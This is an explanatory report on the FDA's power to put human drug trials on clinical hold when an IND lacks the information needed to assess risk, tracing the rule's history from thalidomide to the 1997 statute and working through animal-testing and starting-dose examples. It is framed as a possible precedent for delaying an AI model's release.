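# Insufficient information as a ground for FDA clinical holds, and whether an AI release hold could rest on it

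## How a drug trial starts in the United States, and what a clinical hold does

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines, can order a clinical hold, which delays a proposed study of a drug in people or suspends one already running. FDA can issue a hold because it thinks the study is too dangerous, or because the paperwork has too little information to judge the danger. In the second case, FDA doesn't have to show that the drug has harmed anyone. A government that wanted to delay the release of an AI model because testing was incomplete might cite this power as a precedent. Whether the precedent is a good one depends on how drug trials are started and stopped.

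### Who files what

American law bars anyone from shipping a drug across state lines until FDA has approved it for sale. But nobody can show that a drug deserves approval without first giving it to people. An investigational new drug application, or IND, is a request for an exemption from the ban so that a study in humans can take place, according to *Administrative Processing of Clinical Holds for Investigational New Drug Applications* (2026), the staff manual of the FDA center that handles vaccines, gene therapies and other biological products.

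The sponsor files the IND. eCFR's *Investigational New Drug Application* (1987), the federal rules on the subject, defines the sponsor as whoever takes responsibility for the study and initiates it. This is often a drug company, but it can also be a university, a government agency or a single doctor. A company doesn't usually treat the volunteers itself. Investigators, typically doctors, give them the drug and watch what happens. The IND contains a general research plan, a protocol (the detailed design) for each study, and the animal results and manufacturing information that the sponsor offers to justify giving the drug to people.

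Testing generally goes through three phases, which can overlap. In Phase 1, people take the drug for the first time. Investigators usually give it to 20 to 80 patients or healthy volunteers to learn what the body does with it and which side effects appear as the dose goes up. Phase 2 tests whether the drug works against a particular disease, usually in no more than several hundred patients. Phase 3 tests it in several hundred to several thousand people and gives FDA the evidence on benefits and risks that it needs to decide whether the drug can go on sale. FDA's review concentrates on the subjects' safety in Phase 1, and in Phases 2 and 3 it also considers whether the science is good enough to support a later decision on approval.

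### Thirty days, then the study may begin

Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a study "may begin 30 days after" FDA receives the sponsor's investigational new drug application (IND). FDA can let the sponsor start earlier, or it can impose a hold. If it does neither, the IND goes into effect automatically after 30 days.

FDA does not approve new INDs. Cancer Consortium's *FDA Submission FAQ* tells researchers that FDA doesn't use the word "approval" for them, although the agency may send a "Study May Proceed" letter. According to the University of North Carolina's guide *IND Application Process*, FDA doesn't typically write to tell sponsors that they have cleared the review. A sponsor that hears nothing for 30 days can start giving people the drug, provided that an institutional review board (IRB), the ethics committee that oversees research on humans, has approved the study.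 By contrast, nobody may sell a finished drug until FDA approves it.

The default gives FDA's reviewers little time, and FDA has cited this to defend its ability to impose holds abruptly. When it was writing the IND rules, some commenters wanted sponsors to have a right to talk to the reviewing official before a hold took effect. One commenter accepted immediate holds where the safety and rights of subjects were at stake, but wanted every other hold to wait until the sponsor had exhausted its appeals. FDA answered in *New Drug Antibiotic and Biologic Drug Product Regulations Part 3* that its procedures had to suit a process that "gives reviewers little time to decide" whether studies should begin or continue. Under the current rules, FDA can impose a hold by phone.

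Once an IND is in effect, a sponsor can start another study under it without a new 30-day wait, as long as it has sent FDA the protocol and the IRB has approved it. FDA can still impose a hold at any time, but by then people may already be taking the drug. For emergency research on patients who can't give consent, however, the sponsor needs FDA's written authorization before it starts.

FDA's communications with a sponsor are advisory unless they come with a hold order. So if the agency only writes that the file is deficient and that it wants more data, the sponsor doesn't have to change the study or even reply. FDA can also terminate an IND, but it generally tries informal discussion or a hold first.

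### What a hold stops, and on what grounds

If a clinical hold is imposed before a study starts, nobody may receive the drug. If the study is already underway, investigators can't put new subjects on the drug and should take existing subjects off it unless FDA specifically permits them to continue in the interest of their safety. According to *Responding to a Clinical Hold*, a National Institutes of Health guide for companies, the question for those patients is whether the potential benefits of staying on treatment outweigh the risks.

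A full hold covers every study under the IND. A partial hold stops only some of the work, such as one protocol or part of a protocol. The 2018 manual from FDA's drug center, *IND Clinical Holds*, also allows a partial hold that lets the currently proposed trials go ahead but bars the sponsor from starting more until it has made the corrections FDA asked for. FDA's *Phase 1 IND Procedures and Policies* still lists this manual.

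FDA can't impose a hold for any reason it likes. For a Phase 1 study, the eCFR text has five grounds:

- The study exposes or would expose subjects to an unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury (the unreasonable-risk ground).
- The investigators lack the training and experience to conduct the study.
- The investigator brochure, which tells investigators what the sponsor knows about the drug, is misleading, erroneous or materially incomplete.
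- The IND lacks the required information needed to assess the risks to subjects (the insufficient-information ground).
- The drug is for a life-threatening disease that affects both sexes, and the study shuts out men or women who could have children because of a possible risk to their fertility or offspring. This one has several exceptions.

For Phases 2 and 3 FDA can use any of these and one more:

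- The plan for the study is clearly deficient in design to meet its stated objectives.

Other lists cover expanded access, which means giving an experimental drug to patients for treatment rather than research, and studies that lack adequate controls.

FDA can't stop a Phase 1 study for bad design alone, which becomes a sufficient ground only at Phase 2. In Phase 1, FDA needs a reason connected with the people in the study, and not knowing the risk to them counts as one. One example of a hold reason in FDA's *IND Application Procedures* covers both a product with impurities that point to a potential health hazard and a product whose impurity profile is "insufficiently defined to assess health hazard". So a sponsor that hasn't worked out what its drug contains can be put on hold, even if nothing harmful has been found in it. According to an archived agency handbook, FDA's *Clinical Hold Decision*,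 the drug center uses a hold when it "does not believe, or cannot confirm" that the study can go ahead without unreasonable risk.

### One application, day by day

In an invented example, a small company wants to give its new vaccine to 40 healthy adults, the first people to receive it. It has given the vaccine to rabbits and put the blood results in the IND, but the laboratory hasn't finished examining the animals' organs under a microscope. Because a vaccine is a biological product, the IND goes to FDA's Center for Biologics Evaluation and Research, and the steps below follow that center's manual.

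FDA receives the IND on day 0. Reviewers from different disciplines each review their part of it, and a project manager keeps the calendar. On day 17 the toxicology reviewer sees that the organ results are missing and tells the project manager, who sets up a meeting with the reviewer's branch chief. They agree that the missing results could justify a hold.

Before ordering a hold, FDA has to try to resolve the problem with the sponsor, unless patients face an immediate and serious risk. That exception doesn't apply here because nobody has received this vaccine yet. The center aims to send its questions by day 21, resources permitting, and to give the sponsor a deadline for answering. On day 20, FDA emails the company and asks for the organ results by day 25.

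Many problems are resolved at this point. In its guidance on replies to holds, FDA wrote that discussion can resolve most potential holds, particularly those about inadequate monitoring of patients. A sponsor can often fix an inadequate monitoring plan by rewriting part of the protocol. But rewriting the protocol can't supply a set of rabbit organs, and the company replies that the laboratory needs several more weeks.

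At least two business days before day 30, the project manager sends the team's recommendation to the director of the clinical division, who makes the decision. In the drug center, too, division directors have the power to impose and lift holds, and they can't delegate it further down. Division directors are not the most senior people in the agency. The biologics center's January 2026 revision removed a step in which staff notified senior leadership of a hold.

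The director decides on a hold, although FDA never claims that the vaccine harmed a rabbit. FDA tells the company by phone or email, with a brief explanation, no later than day 30, or by the Friday before if day 30 is a Sunday. If FDA missed that deadline, the company could begin vaccinating people.

FDA now has up to 30 days to send a letter with the reasons for the hold and the steps the company should take. Under the Act, it must also specify the information it based the hold on. The letter may contain other comments on the file, but FDA must mark them as separate from the hold so that the company knows which items are keeping its study from starting. For complicated holds, the center may also offer a call, where the company can ask what the letter means but can't present new data.

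The reply has no fixed deadline. Suppose the laboratory finishes on day 75 and the organs look normal. The company sends FDA the report and a written request to remove the hold. Supplying what the letter asks for, so that FDA lets the study proceed, is called curing a hold.

FDA first checks whether it has received a "complete response". The drug center defines a response as complete if it addresses every deficiency in the hold letter, whether or not it resolves them. A report of badly damaged livers would be as complete as a report of healthy ones, though FDA would answer it differently. If something is missing, the time limit for FDA's decision doesn't start running, and the drug center should tell the sponsor within 14 days, or the biologics center within 30.

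FDA has 30 calendar days to reply in writing after it receives a complete response. It can lift the hold, replace it with a partial one, or keep it in place and explain why. It can also raise new problems it found in the response. The company in this example learns on day 105 that it can start its trial, 75 days later than it had hoped.

If FDA misses this 30-day deadline, the study still may not begin until FDA tells the company that the hold is lifted, whereas before a hold, a study can start if FDA doesn't respond. The company can ask FDA to reconsider the hold, but it can't run the study in the meantime. If every study under an IND stays on hold for a year or more, FDA may declare the IND inactive. Restarting it then takes a new filing and another 30-day wait, and after five years of inactivity FDA may terminate it.

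Karim Mikhail, then acting director of the biologics center, wrote in FDA's *America Must Address Early Clinical Development* (2026) that sponsors don't know what FDA needs for a Phase 1 trial and, fearing holds, routinely send too much data. In September 2026 FDA (2026) opened applications for a pilot in which companies work with research institutions and the agency reviews parts of the file before the formal submission, partly to reduce the risk of a hold. The pilot would not change the 30-day review period. Wicks (2026) reported in *FDA’s Expedited IND Pilot Comes Into Focus*, from FDA's August webinar on the plan, that the clock would still start only when the complete IND arrives.

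## What the insufficient-information ground says and where it came from

The insufficient-information ground is one sentence in the federal drug rules, 21 CFR 312.42(b)(1)(iv). The Code of Federal Regulations' *Clinical holds and requests for modification* (2010) allows FDA to put a Phase 1 study on hold if it finds that the IND "does not contain sufficient information required under § 312 ..." to participants.

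### What FDA has to find

Section 312.23 lists what an IND must contain, from the research plan to any earlier experience with the drug in humans. FDA can't use this ground just because it wants something that isn't on the list. When FDA issued the rules in *New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biologic Drug Product Regulations* (1987), it told commenters that a sponsor doesn't have to submit protocols for later studies it hasn't designed yet, so FDA can't fault a Phase 1 file for having no Phase 3 protocol.

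The list leaves room for argument. Sponsors must describe in general terms how they make the drug, and one commenter thought a schematic diagram should be enough for Phase 1. FDA disagreed because a diagram wouldn't cover the equipment, the purification steps or the tests that show whether a reaction has finished. Without those details, FDA couldn't tell whether the drug contained contaminants or by-products.

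The missing item also has to matter for judging the risk to subjects. For example, sponsors must name the ethics committee that will review each study, because FDA inspects those committees. A sponsor that doesn't have the name yet can add it later. An IND without the name is incomplete, but FDA can still work out how toxic the drug is likely to be.

No fixed amount of information counts as "sufficient". In *Proposed New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biologic Drug Product Regulations* (1983), FDA wrote that the amount needed depends on how novel the drug is, how much researchers have already studied it, its known or suspected risks and the phase of testing. The information also doesn't have to be complete. Several commenters worried that they would have to finish their stability tests, which check whether a drug degrades over time, before starting a trial. FDA replied that tests on the finished product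 could run alongside the trial, as long as the sponsor had preliminary evidence that the product would probably last until the trial ended.

FDA's finding is about the information in the IND, not the drug itself. Suppose a company is already testing a drug in people and has given FDA its animal results. A university doctor wants to run a small study of the same drug and sends FDA an IND with a protocol but no animal results. The doctor can fill the gap by referring to the company's IND, but only with the company's permission. Without that permission, the doctor's IND lacks the information, and under the rule's wording FDA could put the study on hold even if its own reviewers had read the company's results and found nothing alarming.

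The insufficient-information ground is the "cannot confirm" part of the archived FDA handbook's phrase "does not believe, or cannot confirm". FDA still has to find that the file lacks sufficient information, and the drug company Vanda later sued over how much the agency must show.

### How it differs from the other grounds

Suppose a company wants to give a new migraine tablet to healthy volunteers for four weeks, but several dogs that took it for a month had seizures at a dose close to the one planned for people. FDA would use the unreasonable-risk ground because it has the information it needs, and that information shows a serious risk. The company probably couldn't get the hold lifted by sending more paperwork about the same dogs. It might have to lower the dose or produce good evidence that the seizures wouldn't happen in humans.

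Now suppose the company never did a dog study, and a trial like this requires one. The tablet might be harmless, but FDA can't tell. This is the clearest case for the insufficient-information ground, and the company can get the hold lifted by doing the study, if the results support the trial.

A file is harder to classify if the company did the dog study and every dose caused harm. Toxicologists then can't identify a no observed adverse effect level (NOAEL), the highest dose in an animal study at which they saw no harmful effect. If the lowest dose in dogs was, relative to body size, fifty times the dose planned for people, the volunteers might well be safe, but the company can't show it because nobody knows at what lower dose the harm would stop. FDA could reasonably conclude that it can't assess the risk, and the company could cure the hold with another dog study at lower doses. If the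 lowest dose in dogs was instead close to the human dose, FDA could treat the harm as evidence for the unreasonable-risk ground and rely on that ground or on both.

If the company reported the seizures in its IND but left them out of the investigator brochure, the doctors giving out the tablets couldn't assess the risk, even though FDA could. FDA can then hold the study because the brochure is "misleading, erroneous, or materially incomplete". In the 1980s, one commenter wanted FDA to have to show that misleading or erroneous statements were material too. FDA refused because it presumed that such statements were always material. But it accepted that a brochure could be incomplete in ways that hardly matter, so it kept "materially" in front of "incomplete". The insufficient-information ground doesn't have that word and doesn't really need it, because a trivial gap wouldn't stop FDA from assessing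 the risks.

FDA can impose a hold for deficient design only from Phase 2, and such a hold needn't involve danger. Suppose the tablet has passed its safety tests, and the company plans to prove that it prevents migraines by giving it to twelve patients with no comparison group. FDA might know that the patients would be safe and still stop the study, because the study couldn't show whether the tablet works. The plan has to be "clearly deficient", however, and FDA explained that this wording "intentionally places a substantial burden on FDA". The insufficient-information ground doesn't include the word "clearly", and FDA didn't take on the same explicit burden for holds over missing safety information.

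Manufacturing problems can fall under either safety ground. Bad manufacturing isn't on the list of reasons for a hold, but FDA explained in 1987 that it would treat manufacturing problems as an unreasonable risk if they were serious enough. If the company hasn't told FDA how it makes its drug, the ground is insufficient information.

### Later phases and termination

Section 312.42(b)(2)(i) applies the insufficient-information ground to Phases 2 and 3. Similar clauses extend it to studies without adequate controls and to emergency research on patients who can't consent. The text of the ground mentions only "proposed studies", but the opening words of the rule also cover ongoing ones.

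Information that was sufficient for Phase 1 may not be sufficient for later trials. In its 1983 proposal, FDA noted that sponsors need further toxicology studies as human studies get bigger and longer. A one-month dog study might support four weeks of the migraine tablet. If the company then wanted patients to take it for a year, FDA could put the longer study on hold for lack of information, even if nobody in the earlier trial had become ill.

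FDA can also terminate an IND, ending every study under it, because information is missing. eCFR's *Termination*, at 312.44(b)(1)(ii), uses almost the same wording as the hold ground, but refers to the information needed "to assess the safety to subjects" rather than the risks to them. This ground also applies in all three phases.

Terminating an IND is much slower, though. FDA can impose a hold with a phone call, but to terminate an IND it normally has to send a written proposal and give the sponsor 30 days to correct the problem or explain itself. If the sponsor answers and FDA isn't satisfied, the sponsor can ask for a hearing. FDA can skip these steps only if continuing the study is "an immediate and substantial danger to the health of individuals", and missing information wouldn't normally show that. FDA also rarely has reason to terminate an IND over missing information. It wrote in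 1983 that it generally wouldn't terminate an IND if there was any real prospect of continuing the research, and a sponsor can often supply the missing data.

### Thalidomide and the power to refuse

FDA could refuse a drug for lack of information before it had the power to stop trials. FDA's *Drug Efficacy Study Implementation (DESI)* recounts that in 1938 Congress began requiring companies to show that new drugs were safe before selling them. The U.S. Code still includes a ground from 1938 that lets the government refuse an application if it has "insufficient information to determine whether such drug is safe". This ground is separate from the one for refusing a drug because tests show it to be unsafe.

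The most famous case of FDA citing missing data to keep a drug off the market began in September 1960, when the agency gave a new medical officer, Frances Kelsey, an application to sell thalidomide, a sleeping pill already on sale in Europe. Her supervisors thought it would be an easy one for a beginner. In her recollections, published by FDA, Kelsey explained that if the agency didn't object to an application within 60 days, the company could sell the drug. Reviewers could prevent this by declaring the application incomplete, but they had to spell out the deficiencies.

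WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026) reports that Kelsey reviewed the file with a chemist and a pharmacologist, and that they found it "incomplete in many respects". On November 10, 1960, just before the 60-day deadline, Kelsey sent the manufacturer, Merrell, a long list of gaps. According to Scientific American's *Was Thalidomide Safe?*, her letter neither approved nor rejected the drug, but restarted the 60-day review period.

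Some of the gaps were serious. Merrell had sent in reports from about 30 doctors, but many were closer to testimonials than to scientific studies. Animals could swallow large doses without ill effects, but the pharmacologist questioned how well they absorbed thalidomide. They absorbed it very poorly, so they may have been fine because little of it got into their bodies.

Kelsey's objections didn't rest entirely on missing data. In early 1961 she read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* about patients who developed painful tingling in their arms and feet after taking thalidomide for a long time. FDA then had some evidence of harm, but almost no evidence about what the drug would do to a fetus, which turned out to matter most. The drug could damage an adult's nerves within months, and a fetus might be exposed for as many as nine. Merrell had only studied the drug's use late in pregnancy.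 It was unwilling to do another study and offered to put a warning on the label instead.

In September 1961, Merrell brought its investigators to a conference to win FDA over. Kelsey remembered that the criticism of FDA ended when someone asked about pregnancy and "people realized that the data were not there". That November, Merrell told FDA that the German manufacturer was withdrawing thalidomide over possible birth defects. FDA had not predicted missing limbs, and Kelsey described its objections as theoretical, based largely on there being "no evidence that it was safe".

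This is strong support for letting a regulator refuse a drug without proof of harm. The success was incomplete, though, because Merrell had already given thalidomide to more than 1,000 American doctors for research, while FDA had a list of only 30 or 40. Merrell had told some of the doctors that the drug was about to go on sale and that they needn't bother much with records. FDA later linked the trial supplies to ten American cases of phocomelia, in which babies are born with missing or shortened limbs. FDA could keep thalidomide out of pharmacies, but companies didn't yet have to send FDA their safety data before testing a drug on people.

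In 1962, Congress allowed the government to make drug trials conditional on reports of earlier tests "adequate to justify the proposed clinical testing". The provision was part of the amendments best known for requiring proof that drugs work. Its original wording specifically mentioned animal tests. Congress changed this to "nonclinical tests" in 2022, according to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code's *New drugs*, so a sponsor may be able to justify a trial with other kinds of evidence.

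### From practice to rule, 1983 to 1987

FDA was delaying trials for lack of information before any rule specified when it could. In 1983 it acknowledged that its regulations didn't describe the deficiencies that would justify a hold and didn't require it to explain one. In practice, it told sponsors not to start a trial if it had concerns about a drug's safety or needed more information to assess that safety. The 1983 proposal turned this practice into four grounds for holding a Phase 1 trial, including that the IND did not contain enough information to assess the risks.

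FDA meant the list to restrain its own reviewers. They could no longer hold a Phase 1 study for poor design or a weak scientific rationale unless the weakness bore directly on safety. FDA estimated that this would reduce the number of commercial INDs placed on hold by about 30%. The insufficient-information ground therefore became a written rule as part of a deregulatory reform, and FDA kept it while giving up other reasons for holding Phase 1 studies.

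FDA issued the final rule in 1987, after receiving more than 50 comments on the whole proposal. Its replies about holds addressed complaints about the brochure ground, the design ground, short notice and weak rights of appeal, but described none about the insufficient-information ground. One commenter, objecting to holds over study design, argued that FDA shouldn't interrupt a planned study without a "well-founded concern for the safety of study subjects". As a general principle, that might have ruled out many holds for missing data, but FDA responded only about study design, saying that such holds would spare people the risks of a study with no scientific or regulatory value.

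The final rule lists the grounds for a hold separately and joins them with "or", so missing information alone can justify a hold. In its own summary of the rule, however, FDA wrote that the rule limits Phase 1 holds to situations with "an unreasonable and significant risk to human subjects". Taken literally, that would exclude holds based on missing information, but the rule, not the summary, binds sponsors. FDA was probably contrasting safety with scientific merit, and used the most obvious safety ground as shorthand for the rest.

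### The 1997 statute

The grounds for a clinical hold existed only in FDA's rules until 1997, when Congress added clinical holds to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act through the Food and Drug Administration Modernization Act.

Paragraph (2) of 21 U.S.C. 355(i), which sets the 30-day default, also requires the sponsor to submit adequate reports, which it must certify as accurate, of the basic information "necessary to assess the safety of the drug for use in clinical ...". The submission must also cover the drug's chemistry and manufacturing and include tables of primary data from nonclinical tests or human studies. Congress therefore tied the right to start a trial to the information needed to judge its safety.

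It didn't name missing information as a reason for a hold, though. Paragraph (3)(B) allows a hold on two grounds. The first is that the drug "represents an unreasonable risk" to subjects, taking into account the investigators' qualifications, information about the drug, the study's design, the disease and the subjects' health. A risk of seizures might be acceptable for patients with a fatal brain tumor but not for healthy volunteers. The second is "such other reasons as the Secretary may by regulation establish", including reasons already in the regulations before November 21, 1997. The Secretary heads the Department of Health and Human Services, which includes FDA.

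The insufficient-information ground rests on the part of the statute that allows holds for reasons other than unreasonable risk. It had been in FDA's rules since 1987, so it was among the existing reasons that Congress accepted. FDA might be able to fit some cases under unreasonable risk instead, by arguing that it's unreasonable to give people a drug whose dangers nobody has measured. But that would require a determination about the drug, and FDA doesn't need to make one while its own rule lets it impose a hold because the file lacks enough information.

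The Act requires FDA to specify the information behind a hold, a requirement that is harder to apply when the problem is missing information. FDA presumably has to say what the file contains and why that isn't enough.

Congress made insufficient information a reason to refuse the sale of a drug in the Act, but for trials it left FDA to supply the reason by regulation. FDA could therefore narrow or repeal the insufficient-information ground for trials by changing its own rules. Sponsors would still have to submit adequate safety information under paragraph (2), but FDA would lose its most direct way of stopping a study when they didn't.

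## How much information is enough

Section 312.23 lists the kinds of information a sponsor must send, but the amount depends mostly on the study. A company can send much less if it wants to give ten people one tiny dose than if it wants to treat a thousand patients for a year.

### What goes in the file

Under the eCFR text, the protocol for a Phase 1 study can be little more than an outline that estimates how many people will take part, describes who can't join for safety reasons and sets out the dosing plan. Only the parts critical to safety need detail, such as how often doctors will check vital signs and blood chemistry. By Phase 2, the protocol has to describe every aspect of the study.

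The manufacturing section must contain enough information to assure the drug's identity, quality, purity and strength in every phase. How much is enough depends on the phase, the length of the study, the dosage form and what is already known. FDA expects companies to change how they make a drug during development, so in Phase 1 it concentrates on the raw materials and the active ingredient, and it doesn't expect final specifications until the end of the investigation. If the study is very short, the stability data can be correspondingly limited.

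For animal and laboratory studies, the sponsor must send "adequate information" about the tests that led it to conclude that the trial is reasonably safe. It must also identify the people who reached that conclusion, give their qualifications and state where FDA can inspect the records. For each toxicology study meant mainly to support the trial's safety, FDA wants a full table of the data, not just a summary, so that its reviewers can check the conclusion. If a company reports only that its rats were unharmed, the file is incomplete even if the report is true.

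Earlier human experience is different because a new drug may not have any, and the sponsor only has to summarize the experience it knows about. But if anyone has tested or sold the drug in any country, the sponsor must include the details that bear on safety. It must also list the countries where the drug was withdrawn from the market for reasons that might relate to safety or effectiveness.

The last item on the list covers any other relevant information that FDA requests and needs for its review, so FDA can add to the list by asking.

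Sponsors can also ask FDA to waive a requirement. FDA may agree if going without the information wouldn't pose a significant and unreasonable risk to subjects and there is a good reason for the waiver. For example, the requirement may be unnecessary or impossible to meet, or the sponsor may have another way of satisfying it.

### How guidance fills in the amounts

The rule doesn't specify how many weeks of animal testing are "adequate", or in how many species. FDA answers such questions in guidance documents, which describe one way to meet the rule and don't bind sponsors or the agency. When FDA writes in guidance that a sponsor "should" do a study, it is recommending the study, and the sponsor can do something else that satisfies the statute and the regulations.

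A company that skips a study recommended in FDA guidance hasn't necessarily broken any rule. To impose a hold for insufficient information, FDA still has to find that the information is insufficient without that study. But a company that departs from the guidance has to persuade reviewers who probably agree with it, so following it is usually easier. In *Vanda Pharmaceuticals, Inc. v. Food and Drug Administration*, a dispute over a nine-month dog study, Vanda accused FDA of treating one guidance as binding, but the court accepted that the guidance was only a policy statement.

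The guidance in that dispute was FDA's *M3(R2) Nonclinical Safety Studies for the Conduct of Human Clinical Trials* (2010). It is the American version of a text agreed through the International Conference on Harmonisation (ICH), where regulators from the United States, the European Union and Japan try to align their requirements. Its basic principle is that animals should take a drug for at least as long as people will, up to a maximum duration. The sponsor should use two species of mammal, including one non-rodent.

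| Longest time anyone takes the drug in the trial | Minimum study in rodents | Minimum study in nonrodents |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 2 weeks | 2 weeks | 2 weeks |
| 2 weeks to 6 months | As long as the trial | As long as the trial |
| More than 6 months | 6 months | 9 months |

A company planning a four-week trial needs four-week studies in, for example, rats and dogs. For a one-year trial, it needs six-month studies in rats and nine-month studies in dogs.

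FDA allows some exceptions. A sponsor can start a trial of more than three months with only three-month animal studies if FDA has the complete results of longer studies before anyone takes the drug for more than three months. A six-month dog study can replace a nine-month one if people will take the drug only occasionally, such as a pill for migraine attacks rather than a daily tablet to prevent them. For advanced cancer and other serious diseases without an effective treatment, a sponsor may be able to shorten, postpone or omit some studies.

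The schedule covers only studies of repeated doses. Before the first human dose, sponsors should generally also test the drug's effects on the heart and circulation, the lungs and the nervous system. A test for gene mutations is usually enough to support a single dose in people. For repeated doses, FDA recommends a second test that can detect chromosome damage.

The requirements are much lighter for a "microdose" trial, in which researchers give people a trace of a drug to see, for instance, where in the body it goes. In the simplest version, each person receives no more than 100 micrograms in total, and no more than a hundredth of either the NOAEL or the dose that has a pharmacological effect. The sponsor needs a single-dose toxicity study in just one species, usually a rodent, and FDA doesn't recommend tests for genetic damage.

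Animal studies should last longer before a drug is sold than before it is tested in a trial. If patients will take the drug for between two weeks and a month, the studies should last three months. FDA's reasons are that more people will take the drug once it is on sale, and under less controlled conditions than in a trial.

### Working out a first dose

The animal studies also help determine how much of the drug the first volunteer can take. FDA's *Estimating the Maximum Safe Starting Dose in Initial Clinical Trials for Therapeutics* (2005) describes a method for calculating this dose for healthy adults. It doesn't cover vaccines, or drugs that are first tested in patients because they are too toxic for healthy people.

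The company behind the four-week trial of the migraine tablet might have tested several dose levels in rats and dogs, also for four weeks. FDA's method starts from the NOAEL, the highest dose that doesn't cause significantly more harm than is seen in a control group. In this example, the NOAEL is 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight (mg/kg) a day in rats and 10 mg/kg a day in dogs. FDA acknowledges that experts will often disagree about whether an effect is harmful. Its rule of thumb is to count an effect as harmful if it would be unacceptable in a healthy volunteer after the first dose.

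The calculation is short:

1. Divide the rat NOAEL by 6.2. This gives a human equivalent of about 8.1 mg/kg.
2. Divide the dog NOAEL by 1.8. This gives about 5.6 mg/kg.
3. Take the lower figure, 5.6 mg/kg.
4. Divide it by a safety factor of 10, which leaves 0.56 mg/kg.
5. Multiply by the weight of a 60 kg person. The highest recommended starting dose is about 33 mg.

The numbers 6.2 and 1.8 come from FDA's conversion table and adjust for body surface area. A small animal has more surface for each kilogram of weight, and it can usually tolerate more of a drug per kilogram. FDA gives humans a surface-area factor of 37, rats 6 and dogs 20. Dividing 37 by 6 gives 6.2, and dividing 37 by 20 gives 1.85, which the table lists as 1.8. The dog dose can instead be multiplied by the table's 0.54, which would make the starting dose 32 mg, a difference due only to rounding.

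This conversion is less exact than its decimal places imply. It is based mainly on research from 1966 and 1970 that compared the toxic doses of cancer drugs in animals and people. Later analyses of those drugs found that a somewhat different formula fit better. FDA kept scaling by surface area partly because it gives a lower starting dose, and conceded that no data showed the best way to convert a NOAEL.

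FDA uses the lower of the two results because, without other information, it assumes that people are as vulnerable as the more sensitive species. A company can choose another species if it has evidence that that species is a better model for humans.

FDA calls the safety factor of 10 a "historically accepted value". It allows for people being more sensitive than animals or absorbing more of the drug, and for problems that animal tests miss. The factor should be higher if there is more reason to worry, for example if the drug did irreversible damage or animals died without explanation. With a factor of 20, the migraine volunteers would start at no more than 17 mg. A factor below 10 may be fine if the drug belongs to a well-understood class and the animal studies were excellent.

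The company can start lower than 33 mg, and might want to if the tablet has a strong effect at a much smaller dose. The method doesn't cover how quickly the company can raise the dose afterwards.

### What happens when one piece is missing

If the lowest dose the company tested, 10 mg/kg, had harmed the dogs, there would be no dog NOAEL, and the calculation would fail at step 2. The company couldn't use 10 mg/kg instead, because FDA doesn't generally treat the lowest harmful dose as a benchmark for a safe starting dose in healthy adults. It couldn't use the rat data alone either, because they would suggest that a human equivalent of 8.1 mg/kg is harmless, even though the dogs fell ill at a human equivalent of 5.6 mg/kg.

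If the company never tested dogs, it could still calculate a starting dose of 48 mg from the rats alone. But it couldn't do step 3, because picking the more sensitive species requires testing both. In this example the mistake is fairly small, 48 mg instead of 33. But if the NOAEL in dogs were 1 mg/kg, the right starting dose would be about 3 mg. A dose of 48 mg would then exceed the human equivalent of the highest dose that dogs could take without harm, so the company would have used up its whole safety factor without knowing it.

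Now suppose both species were tested, but only for two weeks. The calculation still works, and 33 mg might be a good first dose. The problem starts in week three, when the volunteers would have taken the tablet for longer than any animal had. Some kinds of damage take time to build up, and a two-week NOAEL doesn't rule them out for a four-week trial. The company could run longer animal studies, or cut the trial to two weeks and start with the data it has.

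The last piece is the certificate of analysis, a record of the test results for one batch of a drug. Section 312.23 doesn't mention it by name, but it requires the sponsor to describe the limits and test methods that assure the drug's identity, strength, quality and purity. If the sponsor can't show what is in the trial tablets, the failure comes before step 1. A tablet labeled 33 mg might contain 50 mg. It might also contain an impurity that wasn't in the batch the animals took, and then the rat and dog results wouldn't cover everything the volunteers would swallow.

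In three of these four cases, the company could still state an exact starting dose in its IND, so a reviewer who looked only at the dose could not tell that anything was missing.

### Not done, done badly, or impossible to do

The simplest gap is a study that nobody has done, such as the dog study. The FDA and the sponsor both know roughly what would fill it, even if the work takes months.

A badly done study is harder to deal with, because it may still be worth something. Suppose the company tested only two doses in dogs, and the dogs stayed healthy at 10 mg/kg but many died at 200 mg/kg. Nobody knows where between those doses the danger starts. FDA's starting-dose guidance treats widely spaced doses as a possible reason to raise the safety factor, which lowers the starting dose. The lower dose might make up for the poor design, and the company might not have to repeat the study. But if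 the laboratory mixed up the treated dogs and the controls, there is no NOAEL to divide, so a bigger safety factor can't help.

Paperwork problems also vary in importance. If a safety study didn't follow good laboratory practice (the federal quality rules for such studies), the sponsor has to disclose this and briefly explain why. The study may still be usable, but FDA has to decide whether it can rely on the results.

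Poor absorption, the problem with Merrell's thalidomide tests, is a subtler flaw. FDA's 2005 guidance covers studies in which absorption stops rising above a certain dose. If rats absorb no more of a drug at 1,000 mg/kg than at 100 mg/kg, and are healthy at both doses, the company should base its calculation on the lower dose. It should also consider a larger safety factor if the animals absorbed the drug poorly.

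Some questions can't be answered by any available study. Animals can't report headaches, and animal tests are also bad at detecting muscle pain and mental disturbances. Some biological drugs act so specifically on human proteins that hardly any animal responds to them. In such cases, FDA could demand another rat study, but it wouldn't help the company answer the question.

Every first trial in humans begins with some gaps of this kind, because nobody has yet measured how people absorb the drug, break it down or get rid of it. Some questions can be answered only by giving the drug to people, so "sufficient" information can't mean that every question has been answered, or no new drug could be tested. FDA's guidance handles this uncertainty mainly by lowering the dose, and the protocol can add close monitoring.

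I think FDA has to make a different sort of decision here.

If a study is missing, FDA can wait for its results, but if no possible study could settle the question, FDA has to judge whether the remaining uncertainty is acceptable for these volunteers at this dose. That is close to asking whether the risk is unreasonable. Under the waiver rule, FDA applies much the same test to requirements that are impossible to meet.

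### What the animal-testing reforms change

Since 2022, Congress and FDA have widened the kinds of evidence that can fill these gaps. The FDA Modernization Act 2.0, passed that December, made clear that sponsors can support an IND with non-animal data, but it didn't ban animal tests or excuse sponsors from testing. Section 312.23 already accepted laboratory studies as well as animal ones. In its March 2026 draft guidance, *General Considerations for the Use of New Approach Methodologies in Drug Development*, FDA notes that federal law doesn't specify exactly which tests sponsors must do or in what model.

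In April 2025, FDA announced a plan to reduce, refine or potentially replace animal testing. It encouraged sponsors to immediately include results from "new approach methodologies" in their INDs, such as tests on miniature organs grown from human cells and computer models that predict toxicity. FDA's *Roadmap to Reducing Animal Testing in Preclinical Safety Studies* starts with monoclonal antibodies, which are lab-made proteins that bind to a specific target, then moves to other biological drugs and later to new chemical drugs, such as the migraine tablet.

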